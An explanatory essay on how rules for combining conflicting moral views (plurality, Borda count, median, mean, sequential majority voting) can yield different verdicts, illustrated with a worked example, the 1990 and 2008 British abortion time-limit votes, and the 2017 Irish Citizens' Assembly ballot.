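# Combining Conflicting Moral Views into One Collective Judgment

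## The rules for combining views, and one group that gets four answers

Groups often have to settle a moral question on which their members disagree. A parliament that permits abortion must set the week of pregnancy after which it is no longer allowed. A charity that could pay for either medicine or cash grants must decide how much saving a life counts relative to raising someone's income. Somebody therefore has to choose a procedure for combining the members' views into one verdict.

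Social choice theory studies procedures for combining the views of a group's members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out two of the field's basic notions. A profile is the full list of the members' views on one question, and an aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into one collective verdict. Averaging and majority voting are aggregation rules. So is dictatorship, in which the verdict always matches one fixed person's view.

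With only two options, the familiar voting rules all pick the one that more people prefer. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that gives a result for every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds in the right direction when somebody changes their vote. But moral questions seldom have only two possible answers, and with three or more options, different rules can produce different verdicts from the same views.

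### What the members hand in

At a minimum, a member names a favourite option. A ranking of all the options is more informative because it also shows the member's second choice. On some questions, a member can give a number, such as a percentage or a week of pregnancy.

A ranking gives ordinal information, which shows only which option a person places higher, while cardinal information also shows by how much. The percentages in the example below are cardinal in one respect, since 50 per cent is forty points more than 10 per cent, but they do not measure how strongly anybody feels. Two people may both answer "10 per cent" when one would barely mind 5 and the other would think it a disgrace. To take that difference into account, a group would need a measure of strength that is comparable between people, and theorists have long disagreed about whether one exists. Kenneth Arrow, the economist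 who founded the modern field, held that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen replied that a planner who ranks states of society may need such comparisons, even if an election official who counts ballots does not.

Other possible inputs include approvals (a tick for every acceptable option), grades, and judgments on whether a proposition is true. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) mentions all three in discussing how chatbot developers should handle conflicting human judgments. The five rules that follow need only favourites, rankings and numbers.

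### Five rules

- Plurality: the option that most people put first wins, even without a majority. An option's score is simply the number of people who rank it first.
- Borda count: each person gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the highest total wins. With n options, a first place is worth n − 1 points, a second place n − 2, and a last place nothing.
- Median: put all the positions in order on a scale and take the middle one. With an odd number N of people, that is the position of person number (N + 1)/2 in the line.
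- Arithmetic mean: add up all the positions and divide by the number of people, (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)/N.
- Sequential majority voting: the group puts options to majority votes one after another until one is left. In the pairwise form, two options meet, the winner meets the next option, and so on. In the yes-or-no form, members accept or reject one option at a time.

### Twenty-five people and one question

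Suppose a researcher asks 25 people what share of their income the well-off should give to the distant poor, and everyone answers 0, 1, 10 or 50 per cent. The researcher then asks each person to rank the four figures, and people with the same favourite give the same ranking.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
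| 6 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The seven people in the top row think the well-off owe nothing, and they prefer lower demands to higher ones. Everyone else thinks the well-off owe something and prefers any of the three positive figures to 0.

Under plurality, 0 per cent wins, with seven first places against six for each of the other figures.

The median is the favourite of the middle person when the 25 people stand in order from lowest favourite to highest. The seven who favour zero fill places 1 to 7, and those who favour 1 per cent fill places 8 to 13. The middle person is number 13, so the median is 1 per cent.

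For the Borda count, a first place is worth three points, a second place two and a third place one:

- 0 per cent: 7 × 3 = 21
- 1 per cent: 7 × 2 + 6 × 3 + 6 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 44
- 10 per cent: 7 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 6 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 49
- 50 per cent: 7 × 0 + 6 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 36

So 10 per cent wins. The mean is (7 × 0 + 6 × 1 + 6 × 10 + 6 × 50)/25 = 366/25 = 14.64 per cent, a figure nobody proposed.

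Under sequential majority voting, 1 per cent wins whatever order the options meet in, although in other cases the order can change the result. Head-to-head, 1 per cent beats 0 by 18 votes to 7, and beats both 10 and 50 by 13 to 12. An option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, and it cannot lose once it enters a series of pairwise votes. For example, if the chair starts with 0 against 50, then 50 wins but loses to 10, which loses to 1.

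| Rule | What it needs from each person | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a favourite | 0 per cent |
| Median | a favourite, placed on an ordered scale | 1 per cent |
| Sequential majority voting (pairwise) | a ranking, or a vote in each round | 1 per cent |
| Borda count | a ranking | 10 per cent |
| Arithmetic mean | a favourite, expressed as a number | 14.64 per cent |

For a household with an income of $100,000, the duty is $0, $1,000, $10,000 or $14,640, depending on the rule. The 25 people hold the same views in every row of the table.

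### Why the rules part

Plurality counts first places and ignores the rest of each ranking. Eighteen of the 25 people rank 0 per cent last, but it wins because they split their first places among three other figures. Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century founders of the theory of voting, both made this complaint. Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, compared the losing candidates to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third, weaker than either. Condorcet objected that a vote for A doesn't show how the voter compares B with C. *The French Connection* (Barnett, 2021) translates his example, in which 60 voters give 23 first places to A, 19 to B and 18 to C. Head to head, C would beat A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19.

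The Borda count and pairwise majority voting both use the whole ranking, so their disagreement is harder to see. Listing how many people prefer each figure in the left-hand column to each of its rivals makes it clearer.

| | over 0 | over 1 | over 10 | over 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | – | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| 1 per cent | 18 | – | 13 | 13 | 44 |
| 10 per cent | 18 | 12 | – | 19 | 49 |
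| 50 per cent | 18 | 12 | 6 | – | 36 |

The totals are the Borda scores. Borda proved that an option's score always equals the number of votes it would receive across all its head-to-head contests. A majority vote counts only who won each contest, so a 13 to 12 win counts as much as a unanimous one, whereas a Borda count also includes the size of the win. The 1 per cent figure wins two of its three contests by a single vote, while 10 per cent loses one contest by a single vote and beats 50 by 19 to 6. Scholars still disagree about which of these should be the group's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among the defenders of the Condorcet winner, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among the defenders of Borda's. In the article's opening example, with 21 voters and four candidates, plurality, the Borda count and pairwise voting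 each produce a different winner.

Adding up points in this way assumes that every step down a ranking is the same size. Borda argued that if an elector places B between A and C, the ballot doesn't show whether B stands closer to A or to C, so the count should treat the two steps as equal. He also argued that since the electors are equals, a second place from one should be worth as much as a second place from another.

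This is reasonable up to a point, but the number of steps between two options depends on what else is on the list. If 50 per cent is removed from the example and everybody keeps the remaining three figures in the same order, the Borda scores become 14 for 0 per cent, 31 for 1 per cent and 30 for 10 per cent, so 1 per cent now wins. Nobody has changed their mind about 1 per cent against 10 per cent. The six people who favour 10 per cent had ranked 50 per cent between the two, and that extra step had added six points to the score for 10 per cent. The plurality result changes even more. The six people who favoured 50 per cent now name 10 per cent, which moves from a tie for second place to a win with twelve first places. Pairwise votes between the remaining figures do not change.

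The mean and the median use the same favourites but treat the distances between them differently. Of the 366 points in the sum behind the mean, 300 come from the six people who said 50. If they had said 90 instead, the mean would have risen to 24.24 and the median would have stayed at 1. The median is therefore steadier against extreme answers, but it can jump when someone near the middle changes their answer. If one of the six people who said 1 per cent switched to 10, the thirteenth person in the line would be someone who says 10, and the median would rise tenfold. The mean would rise by about a third of a percentage point.

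The median and the pairwise votes agree in this example because the 25 rankings are single-peaked. This means that the options lie on one line and that, on either side of their favourite, each person likes an option less the further away it is. Options on opposite sides can be ranked either way, so somebody who favours 10 may rank 50 above 1 or 1 above 50. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when all rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median person's favourite is a Condorcet winner. Here, 1 per cent beats any higher figure with the votes of the 13 people whose favourite is 1 or less, and it beats 0 with the votes of the 18 people whose favourite is 1 or more. For the same reason, the group would choose 1 per cent over the mean of 14.64, by 13 votes to 12.

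So far the example assumes that everyone answers honestly, but under some rules people can gain by answering dishonestly. A person who favours 50 per cent and expects the mean to be 14.64 can claim to favour 100, which raises it to 16.64. The seven people at 0 cannot counter this by exaggerating, because 0 is already the lowest possible share. In the Borda count, three of the six people who favour 1 per cent could pretend that 10 is the worst figure and rank the options 1, 50, 0, 10. That takes six points from 10 per cent, which then loses to 1 per cent by 43 to 44. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that people can sometimes gain by giving a false ranking under any rule that accepts all possible rankings, always names a single winner and can elect at least three different options, unless the rule is a dictatorship. If the rankings are sure to be single-peaked, nobody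 can gain by misreporting their position when the median decides, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Hervé Moulin.

### Majorities that run in a circle

A Condorcet winner does not always exist. Suppose three people consider only three of the figures. Ines thinks the well-off owe nothing, so she ranks 0, 10, 50. Omar thinks they owe a tenth and that giving more is better than giving nothing, so he ranks 10, 50, 0. Ruth thinks they owe half. She also thinks giving a tenth is worse than giving nothing, because it lets people feel they have paid, so she ranks 50, 0, 10.

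Ines and Ruth prefer 0 to 10, Ines and Omar prefer 10 to 50, and Omar and Ruth prefer 50 to 0. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a majority cycle, and it occurs here even though each person's ranking is consistent.

The order of the votes determines the winner. If the first vote is between 0 and 10, 0 wins and then loses to 50. If it is between 10 and 50, 10 wins and then loses to 0. If it is between 50 and 0, 50 wins and then loses to 10. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who knows the three rankings can obtain any of the three results, even when everyone votes honestly. Plurality and the Borda count both produce a three-way tie, because each figure has one first place and three points. The median of the three favourites is 10 per cent, but two of the three people would rather have 0.

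Ruth's ranking is the only one that is not single-peaked on the scale from 0 to 50, because she puts 10 last even though it lies between the two figures she prefers. Reordering the figures would not make every ranking single-peaked, because a single-peaked ranking of three options never puts the middle one last, and each of these figures is somebody's last choice.

How often cycles occur in practice depends on how people's rankings relate to one another. If every possible combination of rankings were equally likely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, cycles would become more frequent as the number of voters and options grew, and would be probable in a large electorate. Even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. Discussion may also help, by getting people to see the options as lying along one dimension. Experiments that recorded participants'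 rankings before and after they deliberated fit this idea, though the evidence is still thin. Moral questions seem a plausible place to find views like Ruth's, in which a half measure is worse than either extreme.

Different methods for breaking a cycle can also pick different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. C wins under the Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and counts again. B wins under ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest of the three majorities. Arrow's 1951 theorem extends the difficulty to every rule that uses only rankings.

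### Where the rules come from

The Borda count and the Condorcet winner are named after two members of the Academy of Sciences in Paris. Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799) was a naval officer and mathematician. Condorcet (1743–1794), a mathematician and later a revolutionary politician, was the Academy's permanent secretary. On 14 July 1784 Condorcet announced a book on the mathematics of voting, and a week later Borda read a paper to the Academy. *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents* (Brian, 2008) describes how Condorcet then had Borda's paper printed in the volume for 1781, which was already at press. This is why many works give the paper the wrong date. Borda said that he had presented the same ideas in 1770, but no historian has found a record of it. Condorcet's *Essai* followed in 1785. Ramon Llull had already proposed pairwise majority voting in the Middle Ages, and Nicolas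 Cusanus a variant of the Borda count. Borda ended his paper by remarking that it all applied equally to deliberations, since these are only elections among different opinions.

### Views about what is right for everyone

Voters can use a ballot to rank options by personal preference or to record a judgment about how good the options are, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on voting methods. A person choosing where the office should go for lunch is normally reporting a preference. The seven people who answered "0 per cent" were giving a judgment rather than saying what they would like to pay. They think no well-off person does wrong by keeping everything, and this view applies even to people who happily give half. The six who answered "50 per cent" were likewise making a claim about their neighbours' money as well as their own.

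The same rules can combine preferences or moral judgments, but the case for using a given rule depends on which of the two it is combining. If votes express preferences about people's own lives, one natural aim is to satisfy as much preference as possible, so it matters how much each person has at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have shown that, in a choice between two options, total satisfaction is highest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. This argument loses much of its force for moral judgments. A rich man has more to lose than a poor one from a duty to give away half his income, but that does not make him a better judge of whether the duty exists.

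On Barnett's account, Condorcet thought voters were judging which law or candidate would best serve the common good, so an individual voter could be mistaken. He also worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose 25 people face a yes-or-no question with a right answer, and each has a 60 per cent chance of finding it, independently of the rest. The majority then finds it about 85 per cent of the time. If each person's chance is only 40 per cent, the majority is right about 15 per cent of the time. People disagree about whether moral questions have right answers of this sort. Their judgments are also unlikely to be independent when they take their moral views from the same parents, churches and newspapers.

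People who disagree about how to live can often each go their own way without combining their views. They have much less room to do this when they disagree about what is right for everyone. An abortion limit applies both to people who think it too strict and to people who think it permits killing, and a driverless car has to be programmed one way or another before it meets a pedestrian.

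## A sequence of majority votes: the British abortion time limit of 1990

On 24 April 1990 the House of Commons voted on how late in a pregnancy an abortion should be lawful. The government took no collective position, and MPs voted by conscience. The Abortion Act of 1967, which they were revising, set no limit itself but relied on an older Act, in force only in England and Wales. That Act made it a crime to destroy a child capable of being born alive and presumed that this point came at 28 weeks. By 1990 some babies born earlier were surviving, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists advised a limit of 24 weeks. But the medical evidence could not settle the question for MPs who thought abortion wrong well before that point, or for those who thought a woman might have good reasons for an abortion after it.

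Sir Geoffrey Howe, the Leader of the House, proposed a clause with a 24-week limit for the most common ground for abortion, a risk to the woman's physical or mental health. MPs would first accept or reject the clause. If they accepted it, they would vote on five amendments that replaced 24 with another number, in the order 18, 28, 20, 26, 22. The first amendment to win would fix the limit, and if all five lost, 24 would stand. Ministers called this the "pendulum order". This procedure is the yes-or-no form of sequential majority voting.

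Many MPs disliked the procedure. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, the Labour MP Dennis Skinner warned that members might go home after one vote, believing the business was over, and miss a change to the law in the small hours. Alice Mahon, also Labour, suspected that somebody had designed it to confuse. The chairman replied that "the Chair finds it no less difficult". Jo Richardson, who led for Labour, called it a "lottery system" and said that about a dozen "idiots' guides" were going round the building. Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, answered that nobody in her party had suggested another way to arrange the debate, and offered MPs a one-page guide.

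The clause passed its first vote at 11 pm by 409 to 152. The amendments followed, the last of them after midnight.

| Amendment | For | Against | Total voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 weeks | 165 | 375 | 540 |
| 28 weeks | 141 | 382 | 523 |
| 20 weeks | 189 | 358 | 547 |
| 26 weeks | 156 | 372 | 528 |
| 22 weeks | 255 | 301 | 556 |

All five lost, so the limit stayed at 24 weeks. The figures here are from Hansard. The totals in the Christian Institute's *Abortion votes*, a campaign group's guide to how MPs voted, are two higher on each side, apparently because they include the tellers, the MPs who count the votes.

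### Why the pendulum stops at the median

Suppose the MPs' views are single-peaked and they vote sincerely, which here means that an MP votes yes only when the proposed limit is the one they like best among those still available. Each MP's favourite limit then determines how they vote.

| Favourite | 18? | 28? | 20? | 26? | 22? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 weeks | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 20 weeks | no | no | yes | no | yes |
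| 22 weeks | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 24 weeks | no | no | no | no | no |
| 26 weeks | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 28 weeks | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Only the MPs who want 18 weeks support the first amendment. Once it fails, 20 weeks is the best they can still get, so they join the MPs who wanted 20, and later both groups support 22 weeks. The yes vote at the lower end therefore grows from 165 to 189 to 255. At the upper end it grows from 141 to 156.

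A low limit wins only if more than half of the MPs have a favourite at or below it, so the median favourite must also lie at or below it. A high limit wins only if more than half have a favourite at or above it. Since the votes start at the extremes and move inwards, the first limit that can win is the median. If every amendment loses, the median must be the limit that nobody put to the vote. In 1990 the lower side reached 255 votes and the upper side 156, and neither was a majority of 556.

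Black proved in 1948 that when views are single-peaked, the median is also the Condorcet winner, a result known as the median voter theorem. In *Duncan Black*, Vlek describes the committee Black had in mind, which compares every motion with every other and adopts the Condorcet winner if there is one. There can be at most one, because two Condorcet winners would have to beat each other.

To prove this for an odd number N of voters, let m be the median of their favourites and let x be any option below m. At least (N + 1)/2 voters, a majority, have a favourite at m or above. Moving from x up to m takes each of them towards their favourite without overshooting it, so they prefer m to x. The same argument works in the other direction for any option above m. With an even number of voters, the result still holds if the two in the middle share a favourite, as they appear to have done in 1990.

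### What the other rules would have chosen

The votes allow an estimate of each MP's preferred time limit, although MPs never named one on a ballot. The Christian Institute classified MPs by the first amendment they supported. It recorded the Conservative Edward Leigh as favouring 18 weeks, although he later voted for 20 and 22, and Labour's Diane Abbott as favouring 28, although she later voted for 26. It assigned 24 weeks to Clarke, who formally moved all five amendments and voted against each.

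Subtracting each total from the next one on the same side gives the numbers for the whole House. The figure for 24 weeks is the 301 opponents of 22 weeks minus the 156 supporters of 26 weeks.

| Favourite | MPs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 18 weeks | 165 | 165 |
| 20 weeks | 24 | 189 |
| 22 weeks | 66 | 255 |
| 24 weeks | 145 | 400 |
| 26 weeks | 15 | 415 |
| 28 weeks | 141 | 556 |

The two middle MPs, numbers 278 and 279, are both in the 24-week group. Plurality voting would have chosen 18 weeks, which had 165 first choices against 145 for 24 weeks and 141 for 28 weeks, although MPs had rejected 18 weeks by more than two to one. The mean is about 22.9 weeks.

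If MPs rank the limits by distance from their favourite and split the points when two limits are equally far away, 24 wins the Borda count with 1,809.5 points, ahead of 22 with 1,728.5. But if every MP who faced such a tie preferred the lower of the two limits, 22 would win by 1,789 to 1,784.

### How far to trust the estimate

The subtraction assumes that an MP who supported an extreme limit also supported the milder ones on the same side. The name lists in Hansard support this. Of the 141 MPs who voted for 28 weeks, 138 later voted for 26. Only two of the 165 who voted for 18 appear in the list against 22, and one of them, John Reid, also appears in the list for it.

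It also assumes equal turnout, which is less accurate. Between 523 and 556 MPs voted on each amendment, and some skipped particular votes. Tony Blair, for example, opposed 18, 20 and 22 weeks but did not vote on 28 or 26. The estimates for the small groups at 20 and 26 weeks could easily be off by a dozen MPs or more. The median is more reliable because it depends mainly on the vote on 22 weeks. To reverse that result, 24 MPs would have had to change sides, or the absent MPs would have had to favour 22 weeks by a margin of more than 46.

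The assumption that MPs voted sincerely is the hardest to check, and at least one MP's votes do not match what she said. Clare Short told the House that she supported a 24-week limit "with exceptions for hard cases", then voted for 28 weeks and for 26. Harriet Harman praised a House of Lords bill with a 24-week limit and broad exceptions and also voted for 28 weeks, but she listed the 28-week amendment among those that would come closest to that bill. If as few as 21 of the MPs counted as favouring 28 weeks really favoured 24, then 24 would also have won a plurality. The median would not have changed, since these MPs were above 22 either way.

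Short and Harman may simply have been cautious. The pendulum votes came before the votes on exceptions, such as those for serious foetal handicap or grave injury to the woman's health. An MP who liked 24 weeks with generous exceptions, but thought 24 without them worse than 28, had to vote on the number before knowing whether the exceptions would pass. Richardson had tried to avoid this by tabling 24 weeks and the exceptions as a package, but the chairman selected only parts of it.

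Black's theorem does not cover choices of this kind because, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, it fails when candidates differ in more than one dimension. They prove a weaker result: under certain conditions, no rival can win a 64 per cent majority against the mean voter's favourite, though one could still win a simple majority. So the pendulum found a median for the number of weeks, but it could not guarantee that the law as a whole would beat every other combination of limit and exceptions. MPs were soon arguing about what they had decided. When the bill returned to the House in June, Hansard records Michael Alison insisting that their purpose in April had been to choose between time limits, not to remove them all.

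### The power to set the order

If MPs vote sincerely, many voting orders produce the same result. The first limit to pass would have been 24 weeks whether the votes ran upward from 18 (with 400 votes in favour) or downward from 28 (with 301). Kleiner and Moldovanu show in *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting* that, with single-peaked views and simple majorities, the Condorcet winner is elected under every order that always takes one of the two most extreme remaining options next. The pendulum is one of their examples.

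They also show that under such an order nobody can gain by voting insincerely, whatever they believe about the other voters. For example, an MP who wants 20 weeks might fear that rejecting 18 could end in 28. Her vote on 18 matters only if the other MPs are evenly divided. In that case half of them want 18, and they will join her in rejecting 28 and then in passing 20, so she can safely vote no. This works only if they stay for the third vote, so Skinner was right to worry about members going home early.

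Starting with a middle option is riskier. If the House had voted on 24 weeks first, only the 145 MPs who liked it best would have voted yes under the sincere rule, and it would have lost by 145 to 411. The votes on 18, 28, 20 and 26 would then have led to 22 weeks, unless at least 123 of those 145 MPs preferred 26 to 22. Something like this may have happened in Germany, where parliament chose a capital after reunification by voting on four options one at a time. Kleiner and Moldovanu point out that Bonn lost even though it was probably the Condorcet winner.

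Pairwise votes resist this problem when everyone votes sincerely, but they can reward insincere voting. Suppose the House had compared 18 weeks with 24 and then put the winner against 28, with MPs again ranking limits by distance. If all vote sincerely, 24 beats 18 by 367 to 189 and then beats 28 easily. But if the 141 MPs who want 28 vote for 18 in the first round, 18 wins by 330 to 226. In the second round 28 beats 18 by 301 to 255, so a quarter of the House gets its favourite limit by first voting for its least favourite. The tactic is risky, because if just 24 of the MPs who favoured 24 weeks preferred 18 to 28, the final result would be 18. It could not have worked in the pendulum, where a win for 18 would have ended the voting on the number.

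Other MPs could also have defeated such manoeuvres by looking ahead. Kleiner and Moldovanu cite a 1977 result that any sequence of simple-majority votes will select the Condorcet winner if all the voters know one another's preferences and plan accordingly. Whoever sets the order therefore has most power when members do not know how the others will vote, or do not think beyond the vote in front of them. That could well have been true in 1990, when MPs were relying on a dozen competing guides.

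Some parliaments limit this power by rule or custom. Germany's upper house must vote first on the proposal that departs furthest from the status quo. The survey that Kleiner and Moldovanu reproduce lists Britain among the countries with no such practice, so the pendulum was chosen for the occasion. It was a good way to find the median, though it looked like a trick to many of the people using it.

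Ministers and the chairman had more influence over which options MPs could vote on. The limits came in steps of two weeks, so nobody could vote for 23. If 24 of the 145 MPs in the 24-week group would have preferred 23, then 23 was the true median and the House could not choose it. The economists Barberà and Gerber find that a chair's power over sequential votes can include keeping some issues off the floor entirely. That February, Mahon tabled a motion, *Human Fertilisation And Embryology* (Mahon, 1990), declaring an intention to resist any attempt to bring abortion into a bill about embryo research.

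### The votes of 2008

On 20 May 2008 MPs again voted by conscience on the limit, this time only on amendments that would have lowered it. The Christian Institute's *Abortion time limit amendments* lists the results in order.

| Amendment | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 71 | 393 |
| 16 weeks | 84 | 387 |
| 20 weeks | 190 | 332 |
| 22 weeks | 233 | 304 |

Voting upward from the lowest limit also takes the extremes first, so MPs could vote sincerely as safely as in 1990. The same subtraction gives 71 MPs whose first choice was 12 weeks, 13 for 16, 106 for 20 and 43 for 22, while 304 wanted no reduction. The figures for the lower limits are rough because turnout rose by 73 between the first vote and the last.

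The 304 were a majority of those voting, which puts the median at 24 weeks or higher. It is impossible to tell how much higher, because an MP who preferred 26 or 28 could only vote no four times, as would an MP who was content with 24. In 1990, by contrast, MPs had voted on limits both above and below 24 weeks. The general limit in Great Britain is still 24 weeks, with no fixed limit where the woman's life is at risk, where she faces grave permanent injury, or where there is a substantial risk of serious handicap in the child.

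## One ballot read in several ways: the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2017

In April 2017, the members of an Irish citizens' assembly marked their favourites on a ballot paper, unlike the MPs of 1990. Their answers to one question about abortion give a collective answer of "never", "12 weeks" or "22 weeks", depending on the rule used to combine them and on whose answers are included.

The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, set up the Assembly in 2016 with 99 members of the public and a judge, Mary Laffoy, as chair. A polling company chose the 99 at random, within quotas that matched the population in age, sex, social class and region. Their first topic was Article 40.3.3 of the constitution, which voters had added in 1983 through the Eighth Amendment. It acknowledged the right to life of the unborn, "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother". Under an Act of 2013, a woman could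 have an abortion only if the pregnancy put her life at real and substantial risk, including a risk of suicide. In The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared*, the social policy scholar Evelyn Mahon notes that 26 women had legal abortions in Ireland in 2015, while 3,451 Irish women had them in the United Kingdom.

Laffoy later told an Oireachtas committee that the members had heard from 25 experts and 17 campaign and representative groups over five weekends. She stressed that the members could only make recommendations.

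### A chain of ballots

The members voted in secret on 22 and 23 April, and the result of each ballot determined the next question. The transcript published by the Citizens' Assembly (2017) gives the results of the first three ballots.

| Ballot | Options and votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep Article 40.3.3 in full: 12. Do not keep it in full: 79 |
| 2 | Repeal it without replacement: 39. Replace or amend it: 50. No opinion: 2 |
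| 3 | Authorise parliament to decide the law: 51. Deal with abortion in the constitution itself: 38. No opinion: 3 |

If a majority had wanted to keep the article, the voting would have ended there. A majority for repeal would have taken the members straight to ballot 4A, and a majority for constitutional limits would have taken them to 4C. The actual results led to 4B, where members voted on the reasons for which abortion should be lawful and the time limits.

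The Citizens' Assembly's final ballot paper, *Ballot 4B*, listed 13 reasons, from a physical risk to the woman's life to "no restriction as to reasons". Each reason had five boxes beside it: never for this reason, up to 12 weeks, up to 22 weeks, no restriction as to gestational age, and prefer not to state an opinion. Members put one cross on each line. The draft had eight reasons, and members asked for more, including socio-economic reasons and risks to health that fell short of "serious".

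The organisers chose the two time limits, 12 and 22 weeks. One of their medical advisers explained that most women know they are pregnant by 12 weeks, and that doctors can usually end a pregnancy with medication up to that point. After 22 weeks the foetus might be born alive. A member proposed adding 18 weeks because the gap between 12 and 22 seemed too wide, but the advisers saw no medical reason for that limit and the organisers left it out.

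The Citizens' Assembly (2017) reported that 64 per cent of members wanted abortion to be lawful without restriction as to reasons. Of those, 48 per cent wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 44 per cent wanted 22 weeks, and 8 per cent wanted no limit. Mahon puts the number in favour at 52. If that is right, the total must be 81, and the three groups must have had 25, 23 and 4 members.

| Answer to "no restriction as to reasons" | Members |
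|---|---|
| Never | 29 |
| Up to 12 weeks | 25 |
| Up to 22 weeks | 23 |
| No time limit | 4 |

Mahon puts support at almost 60 per cent because she counts members with no opinion as not in favour. There must have been six such members, since 52 is 59.8 per cent of 87. Under its rules, the Assembly excluded them when it calculated majorities.

"Never" on this line means never without a specific reason. Most of the 29 must have accepted abortion in some cases, because 99 per cent of those who expressed an opinion accepted it when there was a physical risk to the woman's life.

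### The same 81 answers under each rule

Never wins under plurality, with 29 votes to 25 for 12 weeks, although 52 of the 81 members rejected it.

If the members are lined up from the strictest limit to the loosest, those who said never fill places 1 to 29 and those who said 12 weeks fill places 30 to 54. The middle person is number 41, so the median is 12 weeks. It would still be 12 weeks if all six members without an opinion joined the same end of the line. But among only the 52 who wanted abortion to be lawful, the median is 22 weeks, because the two middle people in that group, numbers 26 and 27, both said 22 weeks.

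If views are single-peaked, the median voter theorem implies that 12 weeks would also win any series of pairwise majority votes. It would beat "never" by 52 to 29 and 22 weeks by 54 to 27. An 18-week option, which was not on the ballot, would have become the median only if at least 14 of the 25 members who chose 12 weeks had preferred it.

The Borda count needs full rankings, which the members did not give. Single-peaked views leave few possibilities, however. The 29 who said never must rank the options from strictest to most permissive, and the four who wanted no limit must rank them in the opposite order. The 25 members who chose 12 weeks may put 22 weeks second or third, and the 23 who chose 22 weeks may put 12 weeks second or third. The least favourable case for 12 weeks gives these totals:

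- 12 weeks: 29 × 2 + 25 × 3 + 23 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 160
- 22 weeks: 29 × 1 + 25 × 2 + 23 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 156

"Never" also scores lower than 12 weeks, by at least 23 points. The 29 members who prefer it rank it exactly one place above 12 weeks, while the other 52 rank it at least one place below. The 12-week limit therefore wins the Borda count however the members would have completed their rankings, as long as those rankings are single-peaked.

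Calculating the mean requires assigning numbers to "never" and "no limit". If "never" counts as 0 weeks and "no limit" as 40, roughly the length of a pregnancy, the mean is (29 × 0 + 25 × 12 + 23 × 22 + 4 × 40)/81 = 966/81, or about 11.9 weeks. Only four people chose "no limit", so replacing 40 with 24 lowers the mean only slightly, to 11.1.

The number for "never" matters much more, since changing it by one week moves the mean by 29/81 of a week. The seemingly natural choice of zero makes the step from "never" to 12 weeks only slightly bigger than the step from 12 to 22. Someone who thinks the law must never allow abortion on request could reasonably say the first step is several times bigger. If "never" counts as −20, the mean falls to 4.8 weeks.

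An analyst who cares about how many women the law allows to have an abortion could code the answers by that share instead of by weeks. Suppose that 90 per cent of the women who would ever seek an abortion do so by 12 weeks, and 99 per cent by 22. The four answers would then be coded as 0, 90, 99 and 100, and the mean would be about 61 per cent, which corresponds to a limit well short of 12 weeks. The median is 12 weeks on all these scales because it depends only on the order of the answers.

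### Three boxes added together

The Assembly did not use any one of these rules alone. In *Explanation of Wording on Draft Ballot 4B*, Laffoy (2017) told members that because three of the boxes permitted abortion, with or without a time limit, the count would first add them together and compare the total with "never". It would then show how the votes divided among the time limits.

This avoided the vote-splitting that gives "never" its plurality win. It also reflected something the three groups agreed on, since a person who accepts abortion on request at 22 weeks normally accepts it at 10. But the members who chose "never" and those who chose 12 weeks also agreed that abortion on request should be unlawful after 12 weeks, and together they numbered 54, two more than the 52 behind the published result.

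Suppose a chair holds two votes, one between groups of options and one between the options in the winning group. If only people who supported the winning group can take part in the second vote, the way the options are grouped determines the result.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote, winning side only | Second vote, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful, or never | Lawful, 52 to 29 | 22 weeks beats 12, 27 to 25 | 12 weeks beats 22, 54 to 27 |
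| 12 weeks at most, or later | 12 weeks at most, 54 to 27 | Never beats 12 weeks, 29 to 25 | 12 weeks beats never, 52 to 29 |

In the top row, the four members who wanted no limit vote for 22 weeks as the closest option left. A chair could therefore get either 22 weeks or a refusal to allow abortion on request by moving the line between the groups. When everybody takes part in the second vote, 12 weeks wins both times.

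Laffoy's grouping follows the usual legal order, in which parliament decides whether to permit something before it decides on what terms. It also suits people who think the moral question is whether a woman may end a pregnancy without giving a reason. People who think the foetus gains its moral claim gradually, or at some point in the middle of pregnancy, might see the difference between 12 and 22 weeks as more important. A chair who groups the answers has to take some position on which difference comes first.

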